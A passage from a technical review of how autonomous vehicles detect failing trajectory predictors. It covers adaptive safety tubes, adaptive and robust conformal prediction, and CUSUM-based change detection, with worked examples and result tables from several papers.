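Tian and colleagues also tested their monitor on 200 recorded encounters between two cars. They treated one car as the robot and replayed both while the monitor updated its tube. For comparison, they built a hindsight tube from the lowest and highest controls the other driver used over the next two seconds, which a monitor on the road would not have in advance.

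Compared with the full tube, the adaptive tube was much closer in size to the hindsight tube, and fewer recorded drivers entered it. Some still did, and some entered even the hindsight tube. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how the method constructs its limits and to its assumption that the other driver is trying to collide. Real drivers accept gaps that are safe only if the other driver is not trying to collide.

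On average, the adaptive tube was larger than the hindsight tube, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that it remained protective. But the average could be larger even if the tube was too small for the one second when the driver did something unexpected. A better measure would be how often the driver's next actions went outside the limits. The replay also stopped as soon as a car entered the tube, so it did not test whether an override would have helped. The recordings came from the same collection that supplied the weights in the driver's score, so the model may fit these drivers better than others.

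### When the tube grows too late

A tube that changes size can expand around the car, a problem that a fixed tube doesn't have. In the earlier example, the car needs a gap of only 2 metres while its confidence that the driver will brake is high. If the gap is 5 metres when that confidence drops, the tube expands to 8 metres and the car is already inside it. The safety controller takes over at once, but it is no longer guaranteed to get the car out.

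Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, include the vehicle's belief about the other driver in the safety calculation. The vehicle computes how that belief could change over the coming seconds and avoids states from which a change would come too late to keep it safe. The calculation leaves out a kind of behaviour while the probability of that behaviour is below a threshold, and includes it again if the probability rises above the threshold. The paper's comparison of methods lists Tian and colleagues' monitor as lacking a guarantee that a vehicle that is safe now will stay safe.

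They tested their method in simulation with a person crossing a highway who might be a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider. In the simpler version, the vehicle had no failures in 1,000 trials as long as the person's actions fitted at least one type of behaviour it had not ruled out. It finished in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a vehicle that guarded against both types throughout. When the person could also behave like a type the vehicle had ruled out, it failed in 3.3 percent of trials, while the more cautious vehicle had no failures.

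The gap was wider in a more detailed version, where the person also had one of nine possible goals and was trying to cause a failure, which in this version meant a collision or leaving the road.

| Person's behaviour | Belief-based vehicle: failed | Belief-based vehicle: did not finish | Always-cautious vehicle: failed | Always-cautious vehicle: did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the inferred limits | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
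| Free to exceed them | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |

The figures for not finishing include failures, but the always-cautious vehicle mostly ran out of time, which is the freezing robot problem again. The belief-based vehicle nearly always got across when its inference was right, but it failed more than four times as often as the cautious one when the person could exceed the limits it assumed. People who are not trying to cause a collision should be easier to handle. Against a simulated pedestrian or rider who was just heading for a goal, the belief-based vehicle failed in 0.5 percent of trials.

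*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* reports 20,000 trials with a deceptive opponent. The vehicle's inference failed in 475 of them, and 338 of those (71 percent) were unsafe, compared with about 0.5 percent of the trials where the inference held. The paper therefore presents a classifier trained to predict from the starting state whether the inference will fail, and suggests switching to a more conservative filter when failure is likely. Tian and colleagues' car makes a similar switch, but only after the driver has done something the model didn't predict.

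Another safeguard is to keep an escape route while relying on cooperation. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents a method that lets a robot influence a person's behaviour only when the robot has a safe backup action, and tests it on a simulated robot arm sharing a table with a person. Under the same rule, a merging car could edge forward to invite a driver to yield, but only while it could still stop.

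### Confidence in the driver and confidence in the model

In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) have the car edge forward partly to gauge how aggressive the other driver is. The car keeps an estimate of aggressiveness with variance $P$, and calculates its clarity as $1/(1+P)$. Its safety margin grows in proportion to $P$, so it keeps further away while the estimate is uncertain. They compared four versions over 2,880 simulated merges and intersection crossings with one other vehicle.

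| Version | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed margin | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Seeks information, margin does not adapt | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Seeks information, margin adapts | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The last two rows show the effect of the adaptive margin alone, which more than halved the collisions and saved half a second. The fixed margin was still the safest, but each manoeuvre took more than two seconds longer.

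Clarity resembles model confidence, but it measures how precisely the car has estimated a driver's aggressiveness, assuming that the car's model of drivers is correct and that the driver's aggressiveness doesn't change. Under those assumptions, the variance of the estimate can only fall, and its calculation doesn't directly use the size of the car's prediction errors. Clarity can therefore rise while the driver does things the model can't explain, and the car would then reduce its safety margin when it should widen it.

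## Prediction regions that grow after each miss

The Bayesian monitors score a forecast by its probability under some model, such as a Gaussian or a game between two drivers. Conformal prediction uses the predictor's past errors instead, drawing a prediction region large enough to have covered most of them, and needs no such model. An adaptive version enlarges the region after a miss and shrinks it slowly after hits while the vehicle drives.

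### Ranking past errors

Suppose a vehicle has stored 19 errors from its one-second forecasts and needs a circle around the next forecast that contains the true position 90 percent of the time. It sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the eighteenth, say 1.4 metres, as the radius.

A counting argument explains why this works. If the next error is like the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked together. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the eighteenth old error. For $K$ stored errors and a target miss rate $\delta$, the radius is

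$$C=R_{(q)},\qquad q=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil ,$$

where $R_{(q)}$ is the $q$-th smallest error and the brackets mean rounding up. If $q$ is larger than $K$, the vehicle has too few errors to support the target and the region is infinite. A 10 percent miss rate needs at least nine errors, and a 1 percent rate needs at least 99.

The method works with any predictor and doesn't require Gaussian errors. But the 90 percent is an average over all the sets of past errors the vehicle might have collected. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested this on six-second forecasts for vehicles in the nuScenes recordings. They drew 1,000 past errors at random, computed the radius, and repeated this 1,000 times. Average coverage was 90.1 percent, but only 55 percent of the draws gave a radius that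 covered at least 90 percent of the other vehicles. Choosing a slightly higher rank raised that share to 99.7 percent and enlarged the average radius from 24.0 to 26.2 metres.

### When the next error is unlike the old ones

The counting argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Driving often breaks this condition because large errors tend to come in runs.

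Long and colleagues also took a radius of 20.3 metres, calculated from vehicles driving straight, and applied it to turning vehicles. It covered 66.9 percent of them instead of 90 percent. Changing the city made little difference, since the errors in Boston and Singapore were almost the same size. Their predictor held each vehicle's speed and heading constant, so a neural network would probably have smaller errors in turns.

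If prediction errors were exchangeable, a strong guarantee would be possible. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) limits the chance that the vehicle breaks the safety distance at any time in a run, assuming that people behave as they did in the recordings and don't react to the vehicle. The method divides the allowed failure rate evenly among the time steps. A 5 percent rate over 30 steps allows a failure rate of one in 600 at each step, so with 1,500 recorded trajectories, the radius of the prediction region at each step is the second-largest error recorded for that step.

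The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car broke its safety distance in one of 100 runs, and the guarantee allows up to five. The pedestrians came from the same simulation as the recorded ones, so the test did not include a predictor that starts to fail.

### Changing the quantile after each forecast

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeable errors. Their method keeps the target miss rate $\delta$ fixed but computes the radius with an adjusted rate $\delta_t$, which changes after every forecast:

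$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t),\qquad e_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{after a miss}\\ 0 & \text{after a hit.}\end{cases}$$

The learning rate $\gamma$ sets the size of each change. A lower $\delta_t$ selects a higher rank among the stored errors, which gives a larger region. With a 5 percent target, a hit raises $\delta_t$ by $0.05\gamma$ and a miss lowers it by $0.95\gamma$, so one miss undoes 19 hits. $\delta_t$ therefore holds steady only when one forecast in 20 misses, the target rate. If the predictor gets worse, misses become more frequent and the region grows until only one forecast in 20 misses again.

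Like model confidence, the adjusted rate falls when forecasts fail, but it is not a belief about whether the predictor works. Bayes' rule lowers confidence more after a larger error, whereas this update is the same whether the forecast misses by a centimetre or by ten metres. The size of the error matters only because the vehicle stores it and may later use it as the radius.

A large learning rate lets the region respond quickly but also makes it swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès used a rate of 0.005 in a test on stock prices. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed quantile failed to cover the price swings of the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to its 90 percent target. Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, about two years. Such a long window is less suitable for a car than for an investor, because misses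 on five trading days in a row would lower the measured coverage by only one percentage point.

### Scoring forecasts several steps ahead

A planner needs regions for the whole prediction horizon. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, therefore kept a separate adjusted rate and radius for each number of steps ahead, $\tau$. When the vehicle observes a position $y_t$, it compares it with the forecast it made $\tau$ steps earlier:

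$$R_t^{\tau}=\lVert y_t-\hat y_{t-\tau}^{\,\tau}\rVert .$$

If this time-lagged error is larger than the current radius $C_t^\tau$, the forecast counts as a miss. The vehicle has to wait six steps to score a forecast for six steps ahead, which is three seconds with half-second steps.

The lag does not always delay the first miss by the full three seconds, because forecasts made before a driver does something new also go wrong. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts to brake at 3 m/s², and the predictor always assumes constant speed. The one-step region has a radius of 0.3 metres and the six-step region 4 metres. After half a second, the one-step forecast is off by 0.38 metres, which is a miss. The six-step forecast due at that moment, made before the braking began, is off by the same amount but counts as a hit. The six-step forecasts first miss after two seconds, when the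 car is 6 metres behind its forecast position.

The early one-step misses do not enlarge the six-step region, since each region has its own adjusted rate. This is a weakness in the design, because the planner needs the far regions to decide whether to start slowing down.

The score may also use a different radius from the one the planner relied on. After six steps, the vehicle checks the old forecast against its latest six-step radius, which may have changed since the forecast was made. For one-step forecasts the two radii are the same, and Dixit and colleagues prove their guarantee only for that case.

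El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed an update that scores each forecast against the region the predictor issued with it. For forecasts six steps ahead, the update splits into six interleaved sequences, each changing once every six steps. A long-run guarantee then holds for these forecasts too, but a single miss changes the adjusted rate for only one in six of the forecasts that follow.

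They also tested late feedback in simulated series where each error resembled the one before. Adapting helped while the delay was shorter than the series' memory, which is the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 37 percent. Once the delay was about as long as the memory, most of the benefit was gone, and the best learning rate was often the smallest they tried. A U-turn lasts only a few seconds, so it may be over by the time the vehicle has scored a three-second forecast made during the turn.

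### The reference error run

The reference error run uses a target miss rate of 10 percent, a learning rate of 0.05 and a window of the 30 latest errors. Each hit therefore raises the adjusted rate $\delta_t$ by 0.005, and each miss lowers it by 0.045. The radius is the error with rank $\lceil 31(1-\delta_t)\rceil$ when the window is sorted from smallest to largest. An error equal to the radius counts as a hit.

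The result depends on the adjusted rate when the failure begins. The table compares a vehicle whose rate is exactly at the 10 percent target with one whose rate has risen to 25 percent because of thirty earlier hits. Each row shows the values after the update, with the radius in units of the predictor's standard deviation.

| Time (s) | Error | Adjusted rate, starting at target | Radius | Adjusted rate, after thirty hits | Radius |
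|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.055 | 3 | 0.205 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.060 | 3 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.065 | 3 | 0.115 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.080 | 3 | 0.130 | 3 |
| 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.180 | 3 | 0.230 | 0.5 |
| 15.0 | 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.5 |

If the quantile starts at its target, the region widens after the first miss and narrows after 25 good forecasts. If thirty hits in a row have relaxed the quantile, the region widens only after the third miss, one second later, and narrows after 20 good forecasts. Real errors vary, so the quantile is usually closer to its target than in the second case. A predictor that misses 10 percent of the time has only a 4 percent chance of thirty hits in a row.

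In both cases the region stays wide long after the predictor has recovered, because the large errors remain in the window for 15 seconds and the adjusted rate climbs slowly. A vehicle that starts at the target spends 15 seconds with the wide region because of a three-second failure, and covers 315 metres in that time.

The window alone accounts for much of the region's widening and narrowing. If the vehicle never adjusted the rate and used the plain 10 percent quantile of its 30 latest errors, the region would still widen after the third large error and narrow after 28 small ones. When the predictor starts to fail, adjusting the rate widens the region two observations sooner if the rate starts at its target, but no sooner if thirty hits have already relaxed the quantile.

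The run is also easy for the method because all six large errors are 3, so a radius of 3 covers every later one. If the second large error were 3.5, the region would miss it too, and the adjusted rate would fall to 0.01. The formula would then require the thirty-first of 30 errors, which doesn't exist, so the region would become infinite.

Dixit and colleagues replace an infinite radius with the largest error that is physically possible. At a limit of 10 m/s², unexpected acceleration can move a car 1.25 metres from its predicted position in half a second and 45 metres in three seconds. With a learning rate of 0.005, the radius would reach that cap after sixteen ever-larger errors in a row, or eight seconds.

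### What the planner must do, and what the theorem guarantees

The planner used by Dixit and colleagues recalculates the vehicle's path at every step and carries out only the first action. If $x_{t+\tau}$ is the vehicle's planned position and $d$ is the smallest safe distance, the path must satisfy

$$\lVert x_{t+\tau}-\hat y_t^{\,\tau}\rVert\ \ge\ d+C_{t+1}^{\tau}\qquad\text{for }\tau=1,\dots,H,$$

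where $H$ is the prediction horizon in steps. If the other road user ends up inside the region, the vehicle is then at least $d$ away. With a safe distance of 2 metres and a radius of half a metre, the planned path has to stay 2.5 metres from the forecast position.

The theorem covers one step ahead. If the planner finds a path that meets its constraints at every step, then over $T$ steps

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}P\big(\lVert x_{t+1}-Y_{t+1}\rVert\ge d\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta-\frac{\delta_0+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

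where $Y_{t+1}$ is the other road user's true position and $\delta_0$ is the starting value of the adjusted rate. In words, the average probability of keeping the safe distance is at least the target, less an amount that shrinks as the run gets longer.

The proof rests on a result by Gibbs and Candès. Once the adjusted rate falls below zero, the region is infinite, so the next forecast must hit and the rate rises again. The rate can therefore never fall below $-\gamma$. Since every miss lowers the rate and every hit raises it by a known amount, this bound also limits the number of misses.

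With the reference run's settings and a start at the target, that limit is 10 percent of the forecasts plus three misses. Over an hour, at two forecasts a second, the extra three are negligible. But a vehicle that starts afresh with each car and follows it for ten seconds makes only 20 forecasts per car, so the limit is five misses, or a quarter of the forecasts. With a learning rate of 0.005, the extra allowance is 21 misses, which is more than the number of forecasts, so the theorem guarantees nothing over those ten seconds.

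In practice, Dixit and colleagues also keep the adjusted rate from falling below zero. This cancels part of the penalty for a miss, which the proof doesn't account for. With the reference settings, the vehicle could in the worst case miss one forecast in eight over the long run instead of one in ten.

Even when the bound holds, a vehicle can be unsafe during one bad stretch. With the relaxed quantile, the reference run has three misses in 66 forecasts, or 4.5 percent. This is less than half the target rate, but the three misses are consecutive and fall within the first second of the failure. El Halabi and Brandt measure such clustering by finding the window of consecutive forecasts whose miss rate is furthest from the target. In a window of six forecasts that starts with the failure, half are misses.

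*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. But the ordinary guarantee requires new errors to resemble past ones, so it does not apply when the predictor starts to fail.

The theorem applies only if the planner always finds a path, so it doesn't cover some of the most dangerous moments. If the region suddenly grows in front of a vehicle that no longer has room to stop, there may be no path that stays outside it.

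### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to avoid a flying frisbee. The predictor extended the frisbee's recent motion with a linear formula, although the frisbee's flight was nonlinear. The drone replanned 20 times a second and looked ten steps, or half a second, ahead. It stored the last 30 measurements and ran ten learning rates between 0.0008 and 0.13 side by side, giving more weight to those that had recently worked best.

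They compared this with a Kalman filter, which treats the prediction error as Gaussian, and with an earlier method of theirs that estimates the spread by resampling past data. Each row covers 1,000 simulated throws.

| Allowed failure | Method | Planner found a path | Avoided the frisbee in those runs | Average closest distance (Kalman filter = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 0.55 |
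| 2.5% | Resampling | 87.4% | 100% | 2.69 |
| 2.5% | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 1 |
| 5% | Adaptive conformal | 80.9% | 100% | 0.64 |
| 5% | Resampling | 90.3% | 100% | 1.17 |
| 5% | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 1 |

The drone using conformal prediction passed closest to the frisbee. Dixit and colleagues present this as an advantage because the drone avoids needless detours. But at the 2.5 percent setting, it found a path and avoided the frisbee in only 83 percent of runs, compared with 97 percent for the Kalman filter. In about one run in six, the planner failed to find a path, so the theorem's condition did not hold. Dixit and colleagues do not report whether the drone was hit in those runs.

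They attribute the planner's failures to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the learning rate is too large. In the reference run, the radius jumps from 0.5 to 3 standard deviations after a single miss. If one standard deviation is a metre and the safe distance is 2 metres, the vehicle must then keep 5 metres from the forecast position instead of 2.5. A vehicle already passing at 2.5 metres can't move another 2.5 metres away in half a second.

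A smaller learning rate makes these jumps less likely but slows the response to a real failure. Dixit and colleagues suggest a backup controller that takes over when the planner finds no path. In their CARLA test, Lindemann and colleagues instead let the car break the distance constraint with a penalty, so that the planner could always return a path. That path may enter the prediction region, a case the guarantee does not cover.

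### Widening the region before a miss

An adaptive region can respond only after a forecast has failed. Robust conformal prediction instead enlarges the region in advance, to allow for a stated difference between past and future errors. In one version, the designer assumes that most errors will be at most $\eta$ metres larger than before and that a share $\rho$ of them could be any size. Leaving out a small correction for the number of stored errors, the radius becomes

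$$C=Q_{1-\delta+\rho}+\eta ,$$

where $Q_{1-\delta+\rho}$ is the quantile of the stored errors at the raised level.

Long and colleagues applied this to their turning vehicles with $\eta=5$ metres and $\rho=5$ percent. The radius grew from 20.3 to 30.2 metres, and coverage rose from 66.9 to 90.5 percent. A stricter version, designed to reach 90 percent for nearly every set of past errors, needed a radius of 36.7 metres. The designer has to supply both allowances, and there is no obvious way to determine them when the vehicle meets an unfamiliar manoeuvre. A circle with a 30-metre radius would also cover most of an ordinary intersection.

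*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the regions smaller by measuring current conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial prediction errors for those conditions, and the vehicle computes the region's radius from them, adding an allowance for the model's inaccuracy. If that allowance is large enough and the planner always finds a path, the guarantee covers a whole run instead of a long-run average.

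The simulation had a car in a two-lane corridor with two other moving vehicles, whose destinations changed step by step over ten test settings. The measured quantity was the other vehicles' sideways speed during a short initial period. The robust regions met the 90 percent target in all ten settings and almost completely prevented safety violations. Regions from a single fixed set of recordings led to frequent violations when the car planned its whole path at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of these violations even though the regions still missed too often, so the miss rate alone is a poor measure of how safely a vehicle drives.

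Generating the artificial errors increased planning time from 42 milliseconds to just under half a second. The method also assumes that conditions change only once and that the change can be measured. Rahaman and colleagues leave it to later research to handle repeated changes and people who react to the vehicle.

Another option is to compute separate regions for different kinds of scene. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, using a neural predictor on nuPlan, which contains more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The predictor outputs several paths, and they counted a forecast as a hit if the regions around any one path contained the true position throughout. They also used a risk score based on the size of the regions to estimate how much of each eight-second forecast was reliable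 enough to use. The table shows their results for an 80 percent target.

| Scene | Average area of the region | Forecasts that hit | Usable part of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 29 m² | 91% | 3.9 s |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 41 m² | 85% | 2.5 s |
| Lane change | 69 m² | 83% | 0.8 s |
| Intersection | 303 m² | 83% | 1.1 s |

The region at an intersection is ten times as large as in normal driving. One radius for all scenes would be too small at intersections or needlessly large elsewhere. A vehicle that recognises an intersection can use the larger region before the predictor misses. It would still use the small region for a driver who makes a U-turn on an ordinary street, because nothing about the scene indicates the turn.

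Higher targets make the regions much larger. At 95 percent, the average area is 529 m² in normal driving and 1,312 m² at intersections, where forecasts are usable for only half a second. Shu and colleagues chose the cut-off for the risk score, so these times are only a rough guide. Even the 1.1 seconds of usable forecast at the 80 percent target is short for a car travelling at 21 m/s, which takes 2.1 seconds to stop when braking at 10 m/s².

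## An alarm on accumulated prediction errors

Adaptive conformal prediction counts a narrow miss the same as a large one. A vehicle can instead add up evidence from many forecasts, give larger errors more weight, and raise an alarm once the total reaches a threshold. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to neural predictors and recorded traffic. It treats a failure as a change in the distribution of prediction errors that begins at some unknown moment. Statisticians call the search for that moment quickest change detection.

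Guo and colleagues focused mainly on failures that look harmless. In their example, a car ahead swerves slightly around debris. The predictor mistakes this for a lane change, so the autonomous vehicle brakes abruptly and risks being hit from behind. No single moment looks strange, so the monitor must detect errors that are each only somewhat larger than usual.

### The running sum

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a single number $S$. Let $f$ be the probability density of the errors when the predictor works and $g$ their density when it fails. After each error $e_t$, the vehicle computes

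$$S_t=\max\left(0,\ S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right),\qquad S_0=0,$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

The fraction is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. Adding its logarithm is equivalent to multiplying the odds of failure by the ratio, so the method differs from plain Bayes' rule with even starting odds only in its floor at zero. Because of the floor, good forecasts can cancel earlier evidence of failure but can't offset evidence of a later failure.

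For the reference error run, let normal errors have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and let a failure raise the mean by 1. The logarithm then simplifies to $e-1$, so an error of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from the sum and an error of 3 adds 2. The threshold is 5.

| Time (s) | Error | Sum after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 6 (alarm) |
| 2.5 | 3 | 12 |
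| 10.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 14.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The third bad error triggers the alarm. A vehicle moving at 21 metres per second travels 21 metres between the first bad error and the third. Without the floor, the thirty good forecasts would have lowered the sum to −15 and the six bad errors would have raised it only to −3, so the failure would not have triggered an alarm.

The sum falls much more slowly than it rises. If the vehicle keeps updating it after the alarm, the sum drops below the threshold after 15 good forecasts and returns to zero after 24 (12 seconds).

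CUSUM is better suited to persistent moderate errors than Nakamura and Bansal's method. If every error is 1.5, the belief in the predictor under their method stays near 97 percent indefinitely, whereas CUSUM's running sum grows by 0.5 each time and triggers an alarm on the tenth error. The main reason is that their method treats a failure as a much wider spread of errors, while CUSUM treats it as a modest shift in the mean, which fits an error of 1.5 exactly.

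### The trade between delay and false alarms

CUSUM makes the best possible trade between detection delay and false alarms under a criterion that the statistician G. Lorden proposed in 1971. Let $\nu$ be the first forecast affected by the failure and $A$ the forecast at which the alarm comes. Among all tests whose mean time to false alarm is at least $M$ forecasts, CUSUM minimises the worst-case average detection delay:

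$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb E_\nu\!\left[(A-\nu+1)^+\mid e_1,\dots,e_{\nu-1}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\infty[A]\ge M .$$

The expectation $\mathbb E_\nu$ averages over the errors after the failure begins. The two suprema take the worst case over when the failure starts and what errors came before it. For CUSUM, the worst earlier errors are those that leave the sum at zero. $\mathbb E_\infty$ is the average when no failure ever happens. The result limits the average delay, so a particular failure can take longer to detect. It also requires that the errors be independent and that both distributions be known exactly.

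The delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. The table shows both for the example, with two forecasts per second. The false-alarm times come from a standard approximation for independent Gaussian errors.

| Threshold | Alarm after first error, if every error is 3 | Alarm after first error, if every error is 1.5 | Mean time to false alarm, one car | Same, tracking twenty cars |
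|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 1 minute | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 1.0 s | 4.5 s | 8 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 7 | 1.5 s | 6.5 s | 1 hour | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 2.0 s | 9.5 s | 20 hours | 1 hour |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 makes false alarms about 150 times rarer, but it delays the alarm by one second, or 21 metres of travel, for large errors and by five seconds for moderate ones.

### What the vehicle must know about a failure

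A developer can estimate the distribution of prediction errors in normal operation from ordinary recordings, but rarely has enough recorded failures to estimate the distribution of errors when the predictor fails. Guo and Su (2025), in *Dynamic Aware*, used a refined version of the test described below to compare three levels of knowledge about the failure distribution. The average detection delay was 8.2 steps when the test used the true distribution, 9.1 when it used only the mean and variance, and 12.4 when it used neither. In the last case, the test treats a failure as an upward shift of the whole normal-operation distribution by a fixed amount $\kappa$, the smallest shift the designer wants to detect.

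Setting $\kappa$ too large can prevent the alarm, while setting it too small only delays it. In the reference run, the failing errors are 2.5 above the normal mean. If the designer had assumed a shift of 2.5 instead of 1, the alarm would come on at the second bad error instead of the third, and the sum would return to zero after six good forecasts instead of 24. The false-alarm rate would be similar. But persistent errors of 1.5 would lower the sum, so the vehicle would never detect them.

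Underestimating the normal prediction errors makes false alarms more frequent. If the true mean error is 0.8 instead of the assumed 0.5, the average time to a false alarm at a threshold of 5 falls from 8 minutes to about 52 seconds. A change of city or weather could easily shift the mean that much without making the predictor unusable.

Guo and colleagues compared several versions of the test at the same false-alarm rate. They used the average displacement error (ADE) of GRIP++, a neural predictor, on ApolloScape, a dataset of traffic recorded in Beijing. The detection delay was 3 steps with full knowledge of both error distributions, each modelled as a mixture of Gaussians. It was 5 steps with a single Gaussian for the errors during failure, and 8 with a single Gaussian for each distribution. A simpler test, which compares each error with a moving average of recent ones, took 15 steps.

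### Errors that rise and fall without a failure

The first version of the 2024 paper estimated false alarms by shuffling the recorded trajectories 10,000 times and measuring how long each shuffled series took to trigger an alarm. Shuffling breaks up runs of large errors, so the original series could trigger alarms sooner.

Guo and Su found in 2025 that normal errors alternate over time between a low-error mode and a high-error mode, and that a mixture of two Gaussians fits them well. The high-error mode made up 6 percent of GRIP++'s errors on NGSIM, a set of American motorway recordings, and 33 percent on nuScenes. For a second predictor, FQA, the share reached 42 percent on ApolloScape. The number of nearby road users and their speeds did not reliably indicate which mode was active.

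A single CUSUM test handles this badly. If the designer sets it for quiet traffic, an ordinary stretch of large errors triggers an alarm. If the designer fits it to all normal errors together, it responds slowly on a quiet road, where even a moderate error should be a warning. Guo and Su's mode-aware CUSUM instead keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode. At each step, the vehicle works out which mode the latest error more likely came from, compares the error with what is normal for that mode, and updates only that mode's sum. It also adjusts the mode's threshold to the recent variability of errors in that mode.

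They compared the two tests over 5,000 artificial error sequences for each pattern of switching. The table gives their false-alarm figures in steps, converted from logarithms.

| How the mode changes | Delay, single test | Delay, mode-aware test | Steps to false alarm, single test | Steps to false alarm, mode-aware test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 12.3 | 11.8 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Depends on the previous mode | 18.7 | 11.2 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
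| Follows an arbitrary pattern | 17.2 | 12.0 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Independent at every step | 13.8 | 12.9 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

The mode-aware test helped most when each mode tended to persist, cutting the detection delay by 40 percent and making false alarms rarer. It helped little when the mode was fixed. Both tests used the true distribution of the failing predictor's errors, which would not be available on a vehicle, so delays there should be longer.

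The size of this gain on real roads depends on how often the modes switch. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, estimated the chance of a switch at each step as 15 percent for cars following one another on a motorway, 50 percent at intersections with traffic lights and 87 percent at roundabouts without traffic lights. If both modes have a 50 percent chance of switching at each step, the current mode gives no information about the next. This case resembles the last row of the table, where the delay fell by only 7 percent. The 2025 paper nevertheless reports gains of more than 35 percent at urban intersections.

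The mode-aware test can also misclassify a failure as the high-error mode, because it infers the mode from the error. Suppose normal errors come from a low mode with a mean of 0.5 for 80 percent of the time and from a high mode with a mean of 3 for the rest, both with a variance of 1. An error of 3 is then nearly six times as likely to come from the high mode. With an assumed shift of 1, the test subtracts at least 0.5 from the high mode's sum, because the error equals that mode's mean. The test would raise no alarm for any of the six bad errors in the reference run.

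That may be the right answer for detecting unfamiliar scenes, since errors of this size are common in dense traffic. But when a forecast is three standard deviations off, the planner leaves too little room whether or not such errors are normal for the scene, so the vehicle would need a wider margin in the high-error mode as well. Model confidence therefore has to measure more than changes in the error distribution.

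### From steps to seconds

A step is one frame of the recording, so a delay's length in seconds depends on the dataset's frame rate. ApolloScape and nuScenes have two frames per second, and NGSIM has ten. The mode-aware test's delay of 11.2 steps would last 5.6 seconds at two frames per second and 1.1 seconds at ten. A vehicle moving at 21 metres per second would travel 118 metres or 24 metres in that time. The single test's delay of 18.7 steps would last 9.4 seconds or 1.9 seconds.

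Both tests take much less computing time than running several copies of the predictor and comparing their forecasts, a common way to estimate uncertainty. Guo and Su report 5.1 milliseconds per step for the mode-aware test and 4.3 for the single one, compared with 38.7 for running several copies.

The error measure adds a larger delay. All three papers define ADE over the whole forecast, so the vehicle can't calculate it until the last predicted moment has passed. The formulas label each error with the time the forecast was made, and the reported delays appear to leave out this wait. The table adds the wait to the 12.4 steps for an unknown failing distribution, using the forecast lengths from the first paper. For NGSIM, it assumes that the predictor uses every frame.

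| Recordings | Length of forecast | 12.4 steps | Total after the first bad forecast | Distance at 21 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 3.7 s | 78 m |
| ApolloScape | 3 s | 6.2 s | 9.2 s | 193 m |
| nuScenes | 6 s | 6.2 s | 12.2 s | 256 m |

On nuScenes, most U-turns would end before the alarm went off. Scoring only the first step of each forecast would avoid the wait, but those errors have a different distribution, so the published delays would no longer apply.

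*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) avoids the wait in another way. The method splits a road user's recorded history in half and trains an extra part of the network to forecast the second half from the first. The vehicle has already recorded the second half, so it can score this forecast immediately. The score measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit what happened.

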